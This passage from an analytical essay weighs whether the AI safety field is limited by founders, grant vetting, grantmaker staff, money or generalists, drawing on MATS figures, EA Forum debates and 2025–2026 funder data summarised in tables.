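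If many of the extra applicants are nevertheless good, something is limiting how many of them find work. Kidd concludes that "training programs and founders are the primary constraints", but the figures don't establish this, because a lack of salaries, managers or people to assess applicants would produce the same gap. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27 per cent for its winter 2026 programme. If most of the rejected mentors were good, MATS could take them on by expanding, which might need money and staff but not a new founder. Otherwise, the 2.2-fold growth is weak evidence about capacity.

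Kidd answers several objections. To people who think the field lacks good ideas, he replies that many research agendas could absorb more people, and that if ideas are scarce, the field should fund more attempts to find them. To those who fear that fast growth would dilute quality, he says that later selection stages can keep standards high and funders can always slow down. To those who say that great founders need no help, he points to the successful companies that came out of Y Combinator, the best-known start-up accelerator, and to a workshop he attended in 2021–22, without which he would probably have struggled to make the contacts that helped MATS grow.

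His answer on quality drew the sharpest criticism. One commenter, an experienced grantmaker, argued that selection gets harder as a field grows, because people who want its money and prestige learn to look like the people it is trying to select. The commenter thought that MATS participants had been getting worse for several cohorts. Kidd replied that the acceptance rate for participants had fallen from 33 per cent in 2022 to 4.3 per cent in 2025, and that measures of their technical ability had risen. The commenter pointed out that the acceptance rate would also fall if more people were trying to game the process. Kidd's technical measures are better evidence, but they don't address the commenter's complaint that many participants had barely thought about why AI might be dangerous.

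The same commenter said that anyone who only wants the field to grow should join a large employer such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which can hire many talented people. Kidd does not believe that a great founder would do more for the field there than by starting something new, but neither gave figures.

Other readers of *AI safety undervalues founders* asked what kind of founder the field needs. One wanted more good founders but would not urge junior people to try, because founders in AI safety have to make hard judgements with no mentor to defer to, and often never find out whether they were right. The same reader struggled to think of a successful organisation without at least one highly experienced co-founder. Someone else asked whether Apollo had had one at the start. Another reader warned against founding a fifth organisation to test AI models or a fourth to study their inner workings,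 because founding is most valuable where nobody is working on the problem. These comments suggest that the field lacks experienced people with an original and correct view of what is missing, which is a narrower claim than Kidd's. An incubator can supply co-founders and contacts, but it probably can't give founders that experience or such a view in three months.

### Where the comparison with charities weakens

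Charity Entrepreneurship's (CE's) best evidence about founders depends on conditions that AI safety mostly lacks. Its charities start from ideas that CE has researched, and they can often count what they do. CE reports that its charities have reached more than 75 million people. So when one CE charity does much better than another, the founders are a plausible reason.

Catalyze's founders brought their own plans, which ranged from protecting whistleblowers at AI companies to recording mouse brains in order to emulate whole brains. If one of these succeeds and the other fails, it will be very hard to tell whether the founder's ability or the merit of the plan made the difference. The contrast with CE is not absolute, since BlueDot Impact's *Incubator Week* accepts people without an idea and helps them find one, and CE itself has moved away from finished plans.

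Savoie's assumption that nobody else would have done the founder's work is also less likely to hold in AI safety, where large companies have their own reasons to build some of the same things. Mehta saw Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, take over much of what an early version of Coordinal's system did. For that part of the work, the founder contributed a head start of perhaps some months.

Hurford's model of charity founding counted a failed charity as worth nothing, but a failed AI safety project can do harm by speeding up the development of dangerous systems. One commenter on Kidd's post had helped recruit people into the field at workshops between 2018 and 2020. The commenter's clearest effect on anyone was that a participant quit a job outside machine learning to help make OpenAI's models more capable.

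People in AI safety disagree about which organisations are succeeding. Another commenter accused MATS of dropping nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems of alignment. Kidd explained that this referred to two people, both of whom he thought did important research. The commenter then called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation they had come across, but still believed that most of the field, including MATS, had the wrong research priorities. If the commenter is right, another founder as capable as Kidd would add little unless they also chose better problems.

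## Is the real shortage in vetting, funding or something else?

In 2018, Savoie concluded that a shortage of founders, rather than money or ideas, limited new charities. A few months later, in the EA Forum post *EA is vetting-constrained* (2019), toonalfrink reported knowing at least five founders who wanted money to grow and could not get it, and estimated that 10 to 20 young organisations were in that position. The movement had billions of dollars and more capable people than jobs, so toonalfrink concluded that funders could not tell which organisations deserved support.

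### The delegation problem

A funder that cannot solve a problem alone has to delegate parts of it to other people, and it must find out whether they are competent even if they share its goals. Companies review their employees' work, universities rely on prestige and rough measures of quality, and markets reward whatever sells. A new charity offers few such signals, because the people it helps don't pay for its services and the team has no record yet. The funder must either study the application closely or trust someone's recommendation.

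toonalfrink had two hypotheses about why so few new organisations were getting money. Funders might have high standards and believe that weak projects would damage the movement's reputation. Or they might be badly understaffed, in which case they would hold off, or back an established organisation, because they had no time to check a new one. toonalfrink thought both were partly true, and that the standards were too high, but mainly wanted funders to expand their vetting.

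toonalfrink's evidence was two anecdotes and a look at the grants made by EA Funds, which pools donations and regrants them. In the first anecdote, a funder rejected a start-up that had reached the interview stage, explaining that the funder lacked the expertise to evaluate such projects and so relied more on references. In the second, a start-up approached at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which postponed its decision from November to December and then until after the holidays, and had still not replied. toonalfrink also wrote that EA Funds seemed to make mostly safe bets. A commenter replied that this was true of the August 2018 payout but that the next two had included newer projects.

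toonalfrink called all this a personal impression, and had at first posted anonymously so as not to jeopardise projects that might need the same funders' money. Readers had no way to check whether the two start-ups were any good.

### What grantmakers replied

Denise Melchin had the opposite experience managing the EA Meta Fund, which supports projects that build up the effective altruism movement. The fund had just held its first open application round, which drew far fewer applications than expected and left it with time to spare. It funded about a quarter of them, and she was reasonably confident that another half fell below the bar. The rest were borderline, and when she looked into them further, she came back to her first impression. She thought her area lacked projects, and that mentoring and active outreach would help more than extra vetting. A year later the fund was still receiving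 only about 12 applications per round.

Melchin's account is good evidence against a vetting shortage at one small fund. It is weaker evidence for a founder shortage, because all of the fund's earlier grantees had come through personal networks and outsiders may not have known they could apply.

Claire Zabel, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, thought toonalfrink was roughly right but found "vetting" too narrow a word. Her team had already made some of the easy grants. Each further grant took more work, because the case was confusing, the project's team was inexperienced, the project needed a different focus, or nobody had proposed it yet. People often had a vague idea and needed help sharpening it and finding colleagues. Someone who needs that much help is arguably not yet a suitable founder, so Zabel's shortage of grantmakers is partly a shortage of founders too. She wanted more experienced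 grantmakers and mentors. She also suspected that lowering the bar for funding would be bad for the world, though she said she could not easily explain why.

Jan Kulveit, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that the shortage is of time from senior people with good judgement and knowledge of the subject. A grantmaker assessing an AI alignment start-up usually has to consult such people, because junior experts hesitate to endorse anything ambitious. Hiring more grantmakers would therefore help less than toonalfrink hoped. Another commenter doubted that funders need experts at all, since venture capitalists are rarely leading experts in what they fund and rely heavily on the strength of the team.

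The comparison with venture capital works better for a vaccination charity than for AI safety. An investor who backs a bad company loses at most the investment, and finds out within a few years. A funder of AI safety research can pay for work that makes things worse and never find out.

toonalfrink returned to the subject in 2021, after the EA Meta Fund had turned down another project. The team had put its chances at 20 per cent, so a bare "no" contained about 0.3 bits of information (−log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.32), which gave them almost nothing to learn from. toonalfrink suggested that funders make a small first grant quickly, talk to the founder after each period, and stop paying once they lose faith. A donor had treated RAISE, toonalfrink's earlier AI safety education project, in much this way, with a conversation of about an hour each month. When he withdrew, toonalfrink finally had enough information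 to decide to quit. Under this scheme the funder learns about founders by watching them work, and needs to know much less beforehand.

### Why a high bar looks like too little vetting

One commenter observed that how much vetting a funder needs depends on its standards. A funder with a low enough bar needs none, and no amount is sufficient for a funder whose bar is high enough.

Suppose ten teams look equally promising after a quick read, and six of them are good. A funder that wants to be 80 per cent sure before it funds a team will reject all ten, since each has only a 60 per cent chance of being good. The funder could have identified the six good teams with a thorough review, or funded all ten by accepting 60 per cent certainty. The six good teams can't tell from a rejection whether the funder had too few reviewers or was too cautious, as Kidd complains AI safety funders have been.

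The better remedy depends on what the four bad grants would do. The funder should lower its bar if they would only waste money and money is plentiful, but pay for the reviews if they could cause serious harm. Someone could also review a sample of rejected applications in depth and count how many deserved funding. Melchin came closest to such a test in this debate when she took a second look at her borderline cases. She found no hidden good projects, but she must have rechecked very few applications.

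### Fear of risk and a lack of generalists

Perhaps suitable founders exist but find it too risky to try. In *EA is risk-constrained* (2020), Edo Arad argued that people who move into high-impact work often risk their reputation, their finances and their chance of achieving anything. Avoiding that risk makes sense for each of them, but it leaves the movement with fewer new initiatives. He proposed insurance and pension funds for people who take such risks, better norms around failure, and more vetting, since vetted people are easier to trust.

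Arad offered little evidence beyond intuition and a few examples. One reader said they would be thrilled to start a large project but first had to spend a couple of years building a CV that outsiders would respect. Another reasoned that a truly risky project might succeed one time in ten and take six months to test, so a founder would need on average ten attempts, or five years, to find one that works. Few people early in their careers have the savings for that. A sceptic replied that if no funder will back a project, perhaps nobody should make it their main job. That argument holds only if funders can recognise good projects, which toonalfrink doubted.

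In 2026, organisers of AI safety training programmes argued that the field has a greater shortage of generalists than of researchers. By generalists they meant people who run programmes, manage staff, recruit, make grants or found organisations. They counted more than 20 research fellowships, with an expected 2,000 to 2,500 trainees that year, but only about seven programmes and 300 places for everyone else. They said a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom at most five meet the core requirements.

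The organisers based these figures on their own experience and about 30 conversations with senior people, and were recruiting for a new generalist residency at the time. The core requirements include strong commitment to the mission and real knowledge of AI safety, so part of the shortage again depends on how strict employers are. If the organisers are right, though, the same lack of people would explain why both founders and grantmakers are hard to find.

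### AI safety funding in 2025 and 2026

Funding for AI safety has grown quickly. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the funder committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers 13 funders. Its estimates add up to about $1.85 billion for 2026, compared with roughly $570 million for 2025, although some of the money is counted twice and several figures are guesses. Only six of the 13 take general applications, and they account for about $140 million of the 2026 total. The others, including Coefficient Giving, mostly look for grantees themselves or issue calls for particular kinds of work. So a founder unknown to funders can apply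 for only a small part of this money, unless their work fits one of those calls.

Some of the calls are now aimed at founders. The table lists the terms of several funders that support new organisations. Halcyon Futures is an incubator that also makes grants, the Falcon Fund operates through Manifund, and the Transformative AI Fund opened in August 2026.

| Funder | Typical size | Time to a decision |
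|---|---|---|
| Falcon Fund | $25,000–$150,000 | About a week |
| BlueDot Impact, Seed Grants | $20,000–$200,000 | About four weeks |
| Transformative AI Fund | $10,000–$150,000 | Six to eight weeks, currently longer |
| Halcyon Futures | Up to $3 million for a non-profit | Not published |
| Coefficient Giving, Project Tailwind | $200,000 to over $200 million | "Rapid", no figure given |

The largest of these offers dates from September 2026. Coefficient Giving says in *Project Tailwind*, its call for people to start ambitious AI safety organisations, that "top talent is the bottleneck to progress". It is paying for talent scouts and offering a bounty for successful referrals. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a founder can get $200,000 to $2 million to explore an idea, and can ask for $2 million to $20 million for the next stage after as little as three months.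 Tailwind also pays competitive salaries, which removes much of the financial risk that worried Arad's readers. If strong founders still don't come forward, that risk was probably not the main obstacle.

Some grant decisions have become faster. A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. The funder approved $10 million for an institute led by Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, 12 days after their first conversation. A Fields Medallist needs less vetting than most people, so this case is weak evidence of how long an unknown founder would wait.

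Founders waited much longer at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which closed applications for its main round on 22 April 2026 and published its recommendations on 30 September. The head of the organisation that runs the round said its process had caused confusion, a backlash from some evaluators and late decisions, and admitted that some applications the evaluators had recommended did not go through. More reviewers might not have prevented such a delay.

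For years the Long-Term Future Fund was an important source of small early grants. It made 100 to 200 of them a year until 2024, but its public database lists only 20 for 2025. In August 2026 its managers announced in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they were stepping back and closing the fund, with about $3.7 million still to give away. According to Manifund, they attributed the closure partly to institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has one full-time employee. EA Funds, which runs the new fund, is counting on a surge in donations and thinks the field has too few organisations to use the money.

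### What funders say they lack

Coefficient Giving has blamed both a shortage of founders and its own limited staffing. In late 2025 its head of AI governance wrote, in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, that funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support. His examples included technology to verify international AI treaties and better systems for reporting AI incidents. His team therefore designs an organisation, searches for a founder and persuades that person to take the money, which takes far more staff time than answering applications.

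By May 2026, Coefficient Giving had closed one of its calls for proposals to free staff for such searches. That month, lukeprog called AI safety "extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers". He expected a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and wrote that without that person the money would usually sit in an account for another year. A grantmaker who had recently left Coefficient Giving recalled regularly seeing plausibly good proposals wait too long or fail because nobody had time to evaluate them. In September, on the day it launched Tailwind, Coefficient Giving named staff time as the main limit on its own growth and talent as the limit on the field.

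The two statements are compatible if staff can find more founders by spending more time searching. The key figure is then how many suitable founders a month of searching produces, which Coefficient Giving has not published. Aaron Scher made a similar point in a comment to lukeprog. Scher argued that if money is plentiful and strong applicants are few, grantmakers should perhaps stop hiring and do the work themselves, unless searching for founders often succeeds. Scher had seen no evidence to justify confidence that it often does.

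Marcus Abramovitch, who leads the Falcon Fund, doubted that grantmakers were scarce. He estimated that there were about 1,400 people working on AI safety and 50 grantmakers, or 28 people per grantmaker, roughly three organisations of ten people each. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the relevant number is how many people could work in the field if someone funded them, and that creating new organisations is especially slow.

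Scott Alexander, a blogger who has sometimes been a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, could name five established organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well, so he asked how money could be stuck. lukeprog answered that some organisations want donors other than Coefficient Giving, some would spend the extra money on work below its funding bar, and others are waiting for a review. A shortage of vetting explains only the last group.

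Coefficient Giving extended the deadline for its grantmaking jobs because too few people had applied. A disappointed reader later quoted its rejection email, which mentioned over 1,500 applications. lukeprog had already explained that the organisation keeps a high bar partly because managers' time is scarce. So the shortage of grantmakers, like the shortage of founders, could mean that good candidates are missing or that the people choosing can't or won't recognise them.

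Money for small grants sometimes runs out. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, the founders' announcement of their new platform, named grantmaker capacity, not money, as the biggest bottleneck. But in 2026 the platform distributed $1 million among 33 of 581 applications, and according to Manifund, reviewers had endorsed 91. At least 58 endorsed projects therefore received no grant, although an endorsement may not mean that a project deserved funding over everything else.

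Evidence from other open rounds is mixed. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), which covers much more than AI safety, reports 42 grants from 654 applications. Alexander, who runs the programme, wrote that he had refused some great ideas because he couldn't evaluate them deeply enough and others because the money ran out. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) assessed all 800-plus applications to its Alignment Project, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Reviewing on that scale is evidently possible, but these were research projects, which are probably easier for experts to judge than would-be founders are.

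Funders can also make grants without central review. Manifund gives individual "regrantors" budgets to spend on their own judgement. In August 2023 four of them, including Kidd, gave $143,000 to start the research group Timaeus. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, an alignment research organisation to which Coefficient Giving has granted $160 million. Manifund chose this example while raising money for the programme, and one success is weak evidence without a count of the grants that failed.

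### What each explanation predicts

The table lists the signs each explanation would produce if it were the main limit. "Strong" teams are those that would do good work if they had the money. Unspent money fits every explanation except a shortage of money. Slow decisions suggest too few reviewers or, since grantmakers are generalists, too few generalists. A funder with too high a bar could still reject people quickly. Vacant founder places fit several explanations, because good people may not exist, may be afraid to apply, or may fail an incubator's test that is too strict.

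| Explanation | Unspent budgets | Strong teams rejected | Slow decisions | Good organisations fail to raise a second round | Vacant founder places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few founders | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Too little vetting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Possibly |
| Too little money | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bar too high | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fear of risk | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
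| Too few generalists | Yes | No | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| **Observed?** | Yes, at Coefficient Giving, by its own account (2026) | Probably, at grantmaking.ai (2026) and ACX Grants (2025) | Yes, at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) | Disputed: Coordinal failed to raise more (2026); Savoie reported a mid-stage gap for charities | Yes, in AIM's animal welfare round (2025); no similar report from AI safety |
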